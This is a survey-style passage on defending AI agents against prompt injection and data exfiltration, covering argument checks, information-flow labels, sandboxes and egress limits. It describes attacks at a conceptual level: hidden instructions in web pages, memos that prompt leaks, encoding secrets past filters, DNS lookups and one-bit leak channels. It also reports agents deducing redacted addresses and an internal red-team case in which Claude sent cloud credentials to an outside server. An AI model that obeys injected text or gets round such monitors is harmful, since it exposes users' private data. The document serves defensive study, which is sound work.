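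That experiment had 17 scenarios, nine legitimate and eight hostile, and the researchers gave the monitors exact provenance. PACT judged all 17 correctly. The simplified CaMeL stopped every attack but blocked six of the nine legitimate calls, while the simplified FIDES blocked three legitimate calls and missed five attacks. PACT also made no mistakes on 50 further scenarios, on 25 attacks designed with knowledge of how it works, on 30 attacks written after the contracts were final, or on 75 tests in which the agent revised its plan over up to 20 steps.

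Perfect scores are unsurprising when every label is right, because the attacks consist of exactly what the rule forbids. Tests with part of the design removed are more informative. Without roles, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 100 to 40 per cent. The share of attacks stopped fell from 100 to 80 per cent without a record of where data came from across several steps, because text from a web page could pass through a second tool and then look like an ordinary internal result.

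Outside such tests, software has to work out the labels. PACT infers roles mostly from the names and descriptions of a tool's arguments. It infers provenance by looking for matches with earlier inputs and results, and it uses a language model for unclear cases. On 20 real tools, this process got 87.1 per cent of roles and 77.4 per cent of provenance labels right.

The damage depends on the kind of labelling error. PACT still stopped 94.5 per cent of attacks when Fan and colleagues mislabelled 10 per cent of roles at random, but only 40 per cent when they labelled every target as content. They consider trusting a tool's output too much the most dangerous error, because none of PACT's other checks compensates for it. A malicious tool author might cause systematic errors on purpose, because PACT infers the roles from names and descriptions that the author chooses.

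In a week-long trial with 15 tools, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. It did less well on Agent-SafetyBench, which tests many kinds of harm besides injection. There it blocked 74.7 per cent of unsafe cases overall and 65.4 per cent of those involving data leaks, and completed 39.3 per cent of the legitimate tasks. Many of the misses involved clicking through web pages or retrieving harmful information, which a check on the sources of arguments can't catch.

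### Sending no more than the task needs

A call can go to the right recipient and still disclose too much. In *ToolMinimize* (2026), Li and Xu describe a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and full address. The service needs only the city, and its operator can now guess from the hospital's name that the user has cancer.

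An agent can put unnecessary private data in a tool call even when nobody has attacked it. Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests to three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and found such data in 81 to 88 per cent of the tool calls. With explicit instructions to protect privacy, including examples, 36 to 76 per cent of the calls still contained it. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's panic attacks.

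Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, found the same problem in more recent models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus. Their 120 invented tasks covered travel, shopping and healthcare, again without an attacker. The agents completed 96 per cent of the tasks, but they also sent private values without asking, when they should have withheld them or checked with the user, at a rate of about 80 per cent. A hotel booking might include the traveller's passport number and home address because the agent had them and the form had room for them. Fu and Fu cite a survey of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's custom GPTs, in which 36.9 per cent had at least one loosely defined text field, such as "notes" or "context".

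An attacker can get a model to put private data in a tool call without changing the call's destination. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), Dong, Lu and colleagues asked five models to draft a product offer and included the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation in the context. Most sessions also contained a memo claiming that compliance rules required those details. The models put at least one of the four details into the call in 60 of 120 sessions. They did so in 66.7 per cent of sessions when the prompt had no privacy rule and in 26.7 per cent under the strictest rule, which said it took priority over such memos. Under that rule, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing, but the three Claude models leaked details in 8 of 18 sessions. The researchers captured the calls before they ran, so no data reached an outside service.

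Li and Xu's program, ToolMinimize, rewrites calls instead of blocking them. It can remove an optional value, replace it with a more general one, substitute an invented one or shorten it. To measure the benefit, they add up a cost for each private item in a call:

cost = Σ (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company without a data agreement. Necessity is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4, and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. Replacing them with "New York, NY" reduces the total to 0.

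Across 307 calls by three models, ToolMinimize reduced this measure of exposed private data by 81.2 to 92.0 per cent, and every rewritten call kept the fields its tool required. These figures overstate the reduction because the program counts only the private items it detects. In its standard form, it found 43.5 per cent of direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers. A call can also keep its required fields but lose information the task needs. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks to the end, 16 gave equivalent results, and the other four failed because the program had removed addresses from requests for directions.

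The standard form also leaves the body of an email unchanged, because an email needs a body. An optional step asks a language model which details in the text the task requires and deletes the others. In Ana's email to Ben, that step might remove a remark about her budget but should keep the £48,200, because the comparison needs it.

ArguShield decides separately for each argument value whether to send it, ask the user or withhold it. It checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this recipient should have it, then applies fixed rules to the results. For example, it sends a date the user typed for a hotel booking but asks for confirmation before sending a phone number from the user's profile.

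This reduced the rate of unauthorised release from 84 to 9 per cent on standard tasks and from 76 to 6 per cent on high-risk ones. Task success stayed at about 97 per cent if the user approved every request for confirmation, and fell to 93 per cent if the user refused them all. A privacy instruction in the prompt reduced unauthorised release at least as much, but task success fell to between 48 and 87 per cent, depending on the model and type of task. Fu and Fu simulated the user's answers. Real people might misunderstand the questions, or tire of them because about a fifth of all values needed confirmation.

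ArguShield also worked on tools its designers had not written. With the specifications of 26 public MCP servers, it cut unauthorised release from 84.2 to 3.1 per cent without lowering task success.

### Results at a gateway

Redpanda's gateway can keep private data from reaching the model, so later calls have less to leak. Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version with four models and imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. They ran 71 tasks under several configurations, for a total of 3,621 trials. A trial failed if protected data entered the model's context or appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through.

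| Result across the four models | No privacy rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The prompt rules made the models disclose less in their answers but hardly reduced what the models read, and a later tool call could still leak what they had read.

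Some related tasks counted several times in these averages. When Millstone and colleagues gave each group of related tasks equal weight, adding the gateway reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. The researchers chose mostly tasks where the gateway ought to intervene, including ten it was supposed to refuse outright. Only five of the 71 tasks needed no intervention, so the lower completion rate does not show how often the gateway would obstruct ordinary work.

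Removing a value from the results did not always keep it secret. In four answers, agents worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. Another agent repeatedly searched the hidden email field and reported how many records matched each term. The gateway hid the addresses but still let the agent search them, so the counts revealed parts of the addresses.

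### What argument checks miss

These checks work best when each argument has one narrow purpose. A shell command is a single argument that can read files, contact servers and start other programs. A rule that permits a command by name may leave the rest of the command unchecked, as happened with `ping` in Claude Code. PACT requires a command to come from a source trusted at least as much as the user, but a coding agent writes most of its commands after reading files and error messages. If the monitor counted all of those as sources of the command, it would block much of the agent's work. Replacing the shell with specific tools, such as one that only runs the project's tests, gives the monitor arguments it can check.

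Harmful content can also pass through a permitted field. For example, the email to Ben could contain a supplier's false price. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot prevent such cases, including one in which a seller tricks an agent into preferring its product.

Checking provenance alone doesn't stop an agent from calling the wrong tool with trusted values. If the assistant had a tool for sharing folders, hostile text could lead it to share Ana's whole mailbox with Ben. Ana typed both "mailbox" and Ben's address, so the arguments might pass PACT's tests. Progent would block the call if no rule allowed that tool, which is a good reason to combine the two.

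Refusals can reveal information too. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to read a protected file. If the monitor denies permission instead of reporting that no file was found, the agent learns that the file exists and can mention this in a later, permitted message. Chinaei proposes treating the next call after a refusal as possibly influenced by it. This stopped the leak in the one such scenario tested, but it could also block harmless calls.

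Designers have to choose how much to tell the agent when the monitor refuses a call. Progent's detailed error messages help an honest agent find another way to finish its task, but they can also help an attacker learn what the monitor protects. Redpanda's gateway returns only a general failure, which reveals less but leaves the agent to guess why the call failed.

### Who writes the rules

Many developers write security rules only as instructions to the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that agents load when they start work, in which 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding program.

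Turning such instructions into enforced rules can be quick for a small set of tools. Fan and colleagues spent 75 minutes on the contracts for the 15 tools in their week-long trial, and Li and Xu estimate 5 to 15 minutes to mark which data a tool needs. A company with hundreds of tools has more rules to write and must update them whenever a tool changes. Rules on results are even harder to write, because many tools do not declare what they return. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers did so.

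Usually, no single person knows what all the rules should be. The owner of a database knows which fields are confidential, the agent's developer knows which tools it uses, and only the user knows today's task. Redpanda's design lets the data's owner set the maximum access, which the rules for a particular agent can reduce but never extend. Similarly, Progent gives permanent rules from the organisation, developer and user priority over the rules a model drafts for each task. For example, Ana's employer could forbid sending any attachments to outsiders, and the model would add a rule that today's email may go only to Ben.

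Letting a model draft the rules saves labour but adds a source of error. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which the model only extracts facts, such as the recipient Ana named, and fixed rules make the decision. It is safest to extract these facts from her request before the agent reads any web pages, because hostile text on those pages could mislead the model.

Software can check the finished rules for contradictions, but not whether they match what people meant. If Ana knows two Bens and the model puts the wrong Ben's address in the recipient rule, the monitor will let the offer go to him and block the email to her colleague.

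## How can a system tell whether a request carries private data?

A rule that allows email only to Ben is enough when Ana knows in advance who should receive the summary. Other tasks need a looser rule that lets the assistant contact anyone but send them only what they're entitled to see. To enforce that rule, the policy monitor has to determine whether a request contains private data.

The obvious method is to search the outgoing text for the private data. A filter that looks for `48200` would have caught the address that leaked Ana's offer, but it would miss the same figure written in words, reversed, or put into a standard code that the model knows. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a filter that searched for the exact secret, using GPT-4o, now an old model. When the attacker had the model encode the secret, the filter reduced the leak rate only from 56.7 to 50.0 per cent. A better filter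 decodes the text before searching it, but it can decode only the codes its author anticipated.

An attacker can also split one fact across several messages that each pass the filter, as *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out. Rewording is harder to catch. In an example from *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), a note about a bug in a confidential project called Titan becomes a note about the "flagship project", and then "Improved login security". A search for the project's name finds nothing in the last version, although it still comes from the confidential note. The filter can also block an honest request, such as one for product number 48200.

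### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data when the system reads it, then passes the label on to anything the system makes from that data, however much the wording changes. The system therefore doesn't have to recognise private data by its content. Dorothy Denning published the mathematical model behind this method in 1976, for files and program variables. Lan and colleagues, who measured how often a small agent leaked secrets in pieces, note that the method would flag even a four-character fragment because of where it came from.

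A useful label for private data is the set of people who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, only someone entitled to read both may read the result, so the new label is the intersection of the old ones:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

In Ana's case, the labels would be:

| Data | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| The offer of £48,200 | Ana and Ben |
| The three price pages | Anyone |
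| A text drawn from both | Ana and Ben |

Before any data leaves the system, the monitor checks that the data's label lists every recipient. It allows the email to Ben. It blocks a request to a supplier's server if the URL contains information derived from the offer, whether the figure appears as digits, words or code.

The same arithmetic prevents some leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his unread mail, which includes a preview of the quarterly sales from Priya and an email from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't go to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

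Somebody has to supply the first labels. For email, a system can treat the sender and recipients as the permitted readers. In Ana's case, this would wrongly exclude Ben, because the offer came from a supplier and he wasn't copied in. Unless Ana or her employer added him to the label, the monitor would block the email she asked for.

### Two rules for outgoing calls

Reader labels don't show who influenced a decision, so a second label marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything made partly from untrusted data is also untrusted. The monitor can then apply two rules, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls "trusted action" and "permitted flow".

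The **integrity rule** allows a call only if the decision to make it, along with any argument that matters, came from trusted data alone. The **confidentiality rule** allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data. A designer can require one rule, both, or either:

| What the monitor requires | What happens in Ana's case |
|---|---|
| Integrity only | A supplier's hidden text can't get anything sent, but the assistant may send the offer to anyone if it decides to before reading untrusted text |
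| Confidentiality only | Hidden text can still make the assistant send Ben a false summary, but the offer stays with Ana and Ben |
| Both | The assistant can't email a comparison based on the suppliers' pages, unless the rule exempts the body of the email |
| Either | The email to Ben passes because he may read it, and anyone else can get the offer only through a decision free of untrusted influence |

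Kolluri and colleagues use the last option for tools that send data, and the integrity rule for other actions with serious consequences. The last option accepts either condition because people often want to disclose something private, such as a passport number to an airline. If no stranger's text has reached the agent, the monitor treats the disclosure as deliberate. Security researchers call this robust declassification.

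The assumption fails when the agent makes a mistake, such as quoting the £48,200 to a supplier as leverage. If nothing in the agent's context is untrusted, the "either" rule lets that email through. Requiring the confidentiality rule every time would stop the email, but would also interrupt Ana whenever she wanted to share something.

### Labels in the agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) builds these rules into an agent called FIDES. The paper first describes a simple version that keeps one label for the whole conversation. Every message and tool result that enters the context can make this label stricter. Whatever the model writes next gets the label of everything it has read, because nobody can reliably trace which words influenced the output. A tool result's label combines the labels of the call, its arguments and the data the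 tool read.

This is safe, but it would stop Ana's task almost at once. The assistant reads the offer, which only she and Ben may see. The offer is also untrusted because an outsider wrote it. The assistant then tries to fetch the first price page. Ana typed that address herself, but the model copied it into the call after reading the offer, so the call inherits the offer's label. The call therefore fails both rules, and the monitor blocks it even though it is harmless.

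FIDES avoids this by keeping the offer out of the planner's context. Whenever a result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the planner might see an email's date but not its body. For Ana, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The planner searches the mailbox. FIDES stores the offer in a variable, and the context stays public and trusted.
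2. The planner fetches the three addresses Ana typed. Nothing private or untrusted has influenced these calls, so they pass. The pages go into variables too.
3. The planner has a separate model, isolated as in the dual-model pattern, compare the variables. The comparison goes into another variable, labelled untrusted and readable by Ana and Ben.
4. The planner writes an email to Ben with that variable as its body. FIDES fills in the text with its label, checks the call and sends it.

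The policy for the last step requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted body, so the system must judge each argument by its role.

Sometimes the planner needs a variable's contents to continue. It can inspect the variable, but this adds the contents to the context, and the stricter label applies from then on. A less restrictive option is to send the isolated model a question with a fixed set of answers. For example, if a user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the inbox, the planner needs only a yes or no to choose its next step. The isolated model can then extract the date and names into a variable. FIDES records the answer's type in the label, so a policy can allow a yes or no where it would block free text.

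Even a one-bit answer can have serious consequences. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft has approval for external release and accepts only yes or no. That answer decides whether a confidential document leaves the company. Restricting the source to a short answer limits how much information it can send, but doesn't give it the authority to approve the release.

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, 2026). It has also worked with GitHub to label the results from GitHub's official server. The labels mark content from public projects as public and untrusted, and content from private projects as private and trusted. An agent that has read both can't post to a public project, which would have stopped the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub's server. An agent that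 works only on public projects, or only on private ones, can work without interruption. Support in GitHub's command-line agent is also experimental and doesn't yet cover every tool.

### What the proofs cover

Researchers usually measure such systems against a property called noninterference. Suppose Ana runs the same task twice, changing only the offer, from £48,200 to £61,000. If the suppliers can't observe any difference between the two runs, the offer hasn't interfered with what they see.

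For FIDES, Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy. It rules out copying private data into a request, but an outsider might still infer private data from the calls the agent chooses to make. It therefore doesn't cover the earlier case in which a visit to a supplier's order page reveals how Ana's offer compares. The proof also excludes leaks through timing and the length of network packets. They accept the weaker property because full noninterference would forbid practically any outgoing call after the agent had called a tool that might read something secret.

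*The LLMbda Calculus*, by Garby, Gordon and Sands, proves noninterference itself, with qualifications. The proof covers every program in a small language they designed for agents, including code that a model writes during the run. The theorem is about probabilities because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem, which describes the same interpreter that runs the agent.

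A secret may still affect whether a program finishes, for instance because the monitor stops it. A single run leaks at most about one bit this way. But Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL runs its programs inside an ordinary retry loop that its labels don't cover, so an attacker who could trigger enough retries could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

CaMeL can also miss a leak when an instruction doesn't run, because it tightens a variable's label only when the program changes that variable. Suppose a program sets a public note to "yes" and changes it to "no" if Ana's private offer is above £50,000. Her offer is lower, so the note stays "yes" and keeps its public label. Anyone who receives the note and knows the rule can infer that her offer isn't above £50,000. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s, which is a fair argument for checking such systems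 by proof instead of by inspection.

The theorem also covers programs that deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted, for example when a model has sorted an email into one of a few fixed categories. Garby and colleagues prove that this can't weaken the protection of secrets, whatever an attacker writes in the email.

The proofs assume that the labels are correct, though. If someone wrongly marks the offer as public, the system will let the agent send it to the suppliers. The proofs also depend on who counts as an outsider. FIDES's standard policies, for example, don't treat queries to the language model as disclosures, although a company that hosts the model could see everything in them.

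### Checking a shell command by its effects

Labels are easiest to apply to a tool like `send_email`, where the designer knows in advance what a call will do. But many agents also have a shell. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends information-flow control to shells.

A monitor can't determine a shell command's effects by reading the command. One line may start a script that starts several more programs, and what they do can depend on files on the machine or on text they download. A common line in installation guides downloads a script and runs it immediately, so the code isn't on the machine yet when the monitor checks the command. In the FLOWSH paper's main example, a user asks an agent to compare published research with a confidential project. One of the downloaded papers contains an instruction to install a comparison tool. The command that runs this tool names only the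 tool and a design document, and nothing in it shows that the tool will send the document to an attacker.

FLOWSH therefore lets the command run in a sandbox and watches what it does. The sandbox leaves only two ways in or out, files and network connections. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file that the command, or any program it starts, opens for reading. All network traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which records each server the command contacts. The command's label starts from the agent's context and gets stricter with each input:

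```
readers(command) = readers(agent's context)
                   ∩ readers(each file opened)
                   ∩ readers(each server contacted)
```

The command is trusted only if all of these inputs are. If the kernel monitor loses a record, FLOWSH treats the command as if it could have read any file on the machine.

File changes can be delayed, so FLOWSH first writes them to a temporary layer on top of the real files and checks them against the rules once the command has finished. It applies permitted changes automatically and asks the user about the rest. The user has to accept or reject all of a command's changes together, because applying only half of them could, for example, leave a settings file pointing to a document's old name.

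A network request can't wait in the same way, because nobody can take data back once a server has received it. The proxy checks each request before forwarding it, including requests that only fetch a page. It also pauses the command briefly to read the latest file records, so that the check includes files opened a moment earlier. If the rules forbid the request, the proxy returns an error and the command keeps running. The agent can then ask for permission to contact that server and try again.

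The labels stay with the files after the session ends. Suppose Ana's assistant saves the offer to a file on Monday, and on Thursday a script opens that file and contacts a supplier. Even if the figure never entered the model's context on Thursday, FLOWSH finds Monday's label on the file and blocks the request.

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks of their own and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a standard test of command-line work. They ran every task three times. They compared FLOWSH with three ordinary sandboxes. The lax one allows everything, the standard one follows settings from Claude Code, and the strict one allows no file changes and hardly any network access. They also tested a simpler use of labels that treats the output of every shell command as secret and untrusted. In the first set of tests, each system had to request approval for any call it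 couldn't guarantee to be safe, and the approver made no mistakes.

| System | Office tasks completed | Approval requests per completed office task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approval requests per completed Terminal-Bench task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Simple labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
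| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Compared with the lax sandbox, FLOWSH made 5.8 times fewer approval requests per completed office task and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower. The ratios are large partly because the lax sandbox guarantees nothing, so it required approval for every shell command, even one that only read a file. But the simple labels did almost as badly as the lax sandbox on Terminal-Bench, which suggests that most of the gain there comes from monitoring what each command does.

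The researchers planted 19 hostile texts in emails, web pages and other sources. As soon as one reached the model, they let the attacker dictate the model's output, so the results don't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists injection. With nobody available to approve anything, all 51 attacks that reached the model succeeded in the lax sandbox, compared with 3 of 39 in the standard one and none of 40 against FLOWSH. When an approver was present, FLOWSH's first approval request concerned the attack itself in 39 of 45 runs, so the approver hadn't already had to click through harmless ones.

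The zero is strong evidence that the monitor enforces its rules, but weaker evidence about attacks the rules don't cover. Every attack was an attempt to either overwrite a protected file or send confidential data to the attacker's server, the two things the rules forbid. The researchers also set the file labels to suit each office task, which a company would have to do itself.

Without an approver, FLOWSH completed only 58.8 per cent of the office tasks and 61.8 per cent of Terminal-Bench. On office tasks that, like Ana's, mix confidential data with untrusted text, it finished 6 of 27 runs by itself and 21 of 27 with approvals. It finished all 24 of the other office runs without approvals. It also took 17 to 34 per cent longer than the lax sandbox. Another 21 Terminal-Bench runs failed because they needed a program to keep running in the background, and FLOWSH shuts everything down when a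 command ends.

### Label creep

In all these systems, labels automatically get stricter but never looser. As an agent works, more and more of its output counts as secret, until the monitor allows very little, a problem called label creep. FLOWSH has a mild form of it because when a command opens a confidential file and then fetches an unrelated page, the fetch also gets the file's label.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested how much a better arrangement of agents can slow the spread of sensitive markings among them. They simulated tasks without a language model. Each task was a random network of tool calls, usually 20, in which some calls needed the results of others. They divided the calls among several agents and marked some calls as sensitive. Any agent that made a sensitive call, or received context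 from an agent already marked as sensitive, stayed sensitive for the rest of the task. For each arrangement of five agents, they ran ten million simulations and measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran in a sensitive context.

Direct connections helped most, because when every agent can pass results straight to the agent that needs them, no agent in between picks up the label. With 4 of the 20 calls sensitive, the affected share was about 5 percentage points higher than in the best possible arrangement when agents had to communicate through a central coordinator, about 4 points higher in a hierarchy, and about 3 points higher in a ring. Arrangements that used a larger share of the possible connections tended to have a smaller loss, with a correlation as strong as −0.96.

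Using more agents also reduced creep, since each agent has its own context, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped in every arrangement. For Ana's company, that would mean one agent for the mailbox and others for the web, with direct links only where a task needs them.

Even the best arrangement did not eliminate the problem. The simulation probably overstates the practical loss, because it counts every call made in a sensitive context as a loss, including Ana's email to Ben, which reader labels allow. Some loss is still plausible, because if a task needs the result of a sensitive call, no rearrangement can keep that result away from the next step.

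Another approach is to work out which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) estimates this for a small model, Qwen3-8B. It removed 50.0 per cent of the unnecessary labels but also lost a needed restriction in 3.9 per cent of episodes, so the guarantee becomes statistical rather than firm. Costa and colleagues mention a more careful variant, which picks out the messages that mattered and has the model answer again from those alone. The new answer can have a looser label because the model didn't see the other messages when writing it.

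### Relaxing a label on purpose

Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a deliberate and authorised relaxation of a label. Endorsement is the equivalent for trust, and lets someone treat untrusted data as trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes both as controlled exceptions for legitimate work that strict rules would block.

Endorsement can reduce the number of actions a user has to approve. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out ten tasks listed in an email from outside. If the agent reads the email before the user has endorsed it, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user reads the list first and endorses it, that one decision covers all ten. However, the user may also endorse text they didn't see, such as white text on a white background.

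They considered adding declassification to their agent in the same way but decided against it. Whether it is right to reveal private data depends on who will receive it and why, so they preferred to have the user approve each outgoing call. Microsoft's example policy for chat messages follows the same reasoning, and its warning lists the people who would gain access.

*Agent libOS* (2026) sorts permissions to release data by what the system releases, who may authorise it, and where and when the release may happen. Each permission it grants covers a single release of one exact text to one recipient, and lapses if the underlying data changes. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* instead has a language model judge whether a release is acceptable, which saves the user trouble but gives an attacker another model to deceive. *Agent libOS* lets a model block a release or send it to a person, but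 never approve one.

The narrow version matters because small disclosures add up. Ana might reasonably let the assistant tell a supplier whether its price beats her offer, since a yes or no reveals very little. But if that permission stays open, the supplier can keep changing its price and asking again. Her offer is a whole number below 100,000, so seventeen answers are enough to identify it.

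## How can outbound network traffic be restricted?

Egress control uses code outside the model to limit which servers or addresses an agent can reach. The limit is the same whether the agent is following the user's instructions, following a stranger's or making a mistake. Egress control also works when private data has been labeled incorrectly, because it restricts outbound traffic regardless of its contents.

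Anthropic's May 2026 article *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and tricked them into running it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had entered the prompt, software that looks for strangers' instructions had nothing unusual to detect, and a trust label would have marked the text as the user's own. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment work in such a case. Egress controls can block the request, and file restrictions can keep the agent from reading the credentials.

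Designers can choose among five levels of restriction:

| Level | What the agent can reach | What enforces the limit | What Ana loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing outside its sandbox | The sandbox or virtual machine | Live prices and the email to Ben |
| Cached pages | Copies the provider stored earlier | The provider's browsing tool and network | Today's prices, and pages with no stored copy |
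| Exact public addresses | Pages whose full address a crawler has recorded | The fetch tool, and the app that displays the answer | New pages, private links and pages a site creates on request |
| Listed domains | Any address on a permitted site | A proxy, the name lookup or the app's content-security policy | Every site that nobody listed |
| Open access | Anything | Nothing | Nothing, until data leaks |

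The order is only rough, because an allowlist with one well-run site can be more restrictive than a rule that allows every public web page.

### No network

Claude Code has a sandbox built on operating system features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandboxed agent can read files and write to the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Because the sandbox limits the damage a command can do, the agent can run most commands without asking the user, and Anthropic says that permission prompts fell by 84 per cent.

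Anthropic uses stronger isolation for its other products. In the ordinary chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, behind gVisor, a program that shields the operating system from the code. Claude Cowork runs code on the user's machine, in a virtual machine with a separate operating system. Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge whether a shell command is safe.

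A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Anthropic originally put the whole Cowork agent in the virtual machine, but any fault at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the MCP servers that run on the user's computer, so the virtual machine's network limits don't apply to them. If Ana's email tool were one of these servers, it could contact anyone despite those limits, so the policy monitor would still have to check its calls.

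An agent that can look up domain names can leak data even if its connections are blocked. Before a computer contacts a site, it queries a name server for the site's numerical address, and the query may be forwarded to a server run by the domain's owner. If the agent puts private data in the name, the owner can read it. The `ping` command in Claude Code could leak secret keys this way. A sandbox without network access therefore has to block lookups too, or answer them only for permitted names.

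Isolation also makes an agent harder for its owner to monitor. When companies asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork, Anthropic explained that the isolation containing Claude also blocks that software. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring. Outsiders often can't judge how secure the isolation is either. Willison (2026) complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard for him to know how far to trust them, though he praised Anthropic's article as an exception.

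Ana could get most of her comparison without giving the assistant network access. An ordinary program could fetch the three price pages before the session starts and put them in the sandbox as files. The assistant would then compare them with the offer, and Ana would send the result to Ben herself. The assistant couldn't follow a supplier's link to bulk prices, because the program wouldn't have fetched that page.

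### Cached pages and Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does something similar for the whole web. When the user or the model asks for a page, ChatGPT reads a copy that OpenAI already holds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), no live request leaves the company's network during browsing. The attacker's server therefore has no request to log, whichever address the model chooses.

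This works only if the provider collected the copies independently of the user's session. Many fetch tools also keep copies, but they make each copy when an agent first requests the page, and that request still reaches the site.

OpenAI launched the mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations and extended it to personal accounts on 4 June. The company's help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, sets out what it changes as of early December:

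| Disabled or limited | Unaffected |
|---|---|
| Live browsing, which falls back on stored copies | Memory of earlier conversations |
| Images in ordinary answers | File uploads and image generation |
| Deep research and agent mode | Sharing a conversation |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Network access in Codex, the coding agent |
| File downloads for data analysis | Apps that an administrator has enabled in a managed workspace |

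On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services and stops apps from making changes that would conflict with its protections. Ana would probably have to email Ben herself. The stored price pages might also be out of date, so she could get a wrong comparison even without an attack.

Apps are the main gap in company workspaces. Lockdown Mode doesn't turn them all off, because some work depends on them, and each administrator decides which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against letting even a trusted app write anything unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. An app that comments on public GitHub projects would not meet this condition, even though GitHub is reputable. Read-only apps are less risky as a direct means of leaking data, but they give the agent more private data that an attacker could steal through another route.

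A user can also turn the mode off for a single chat from the menu. This helps when a task needs live prices, but it removes the protection in the same chat where the assistant reads strangers' web pages.

### Addresses that are already public

Most users want an agent that can open live pages, so OpenAI has a looser rule for ordinary ChatGPT, explained in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). The company runs a crawler that records addresses on the public web, as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. An address that the crawler found independently of Ana's session is unlikely to contain her private data.

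Before the agent automatically opens a page or loads an image, code compares the full address with the crawler's records. If it finds a match, the request goes ahead. Otherwise, it tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. Like Chrome's check, it would accept the supplier's ordinary price page but normally reject an address ending in `offer=48200`.

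Ana can't open pages that the crawler hasn't found, such as a quotation behind a private link, unless she accepts the warning. The protection then depends on her decision. The warning shows her the address, but an attacker could disguise the figure in it as a product number.

OpenAI reached this rule in stages. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the leak through images to the company in early 2023. According to his Embrace The Red blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the company added a first check on addresses that December. OpenAI didn't publish the criteria for the check, which was missing from the macOS and iOS apps. Rehberger still worries that some developers at the company may not know about the current check when they build a new feature.

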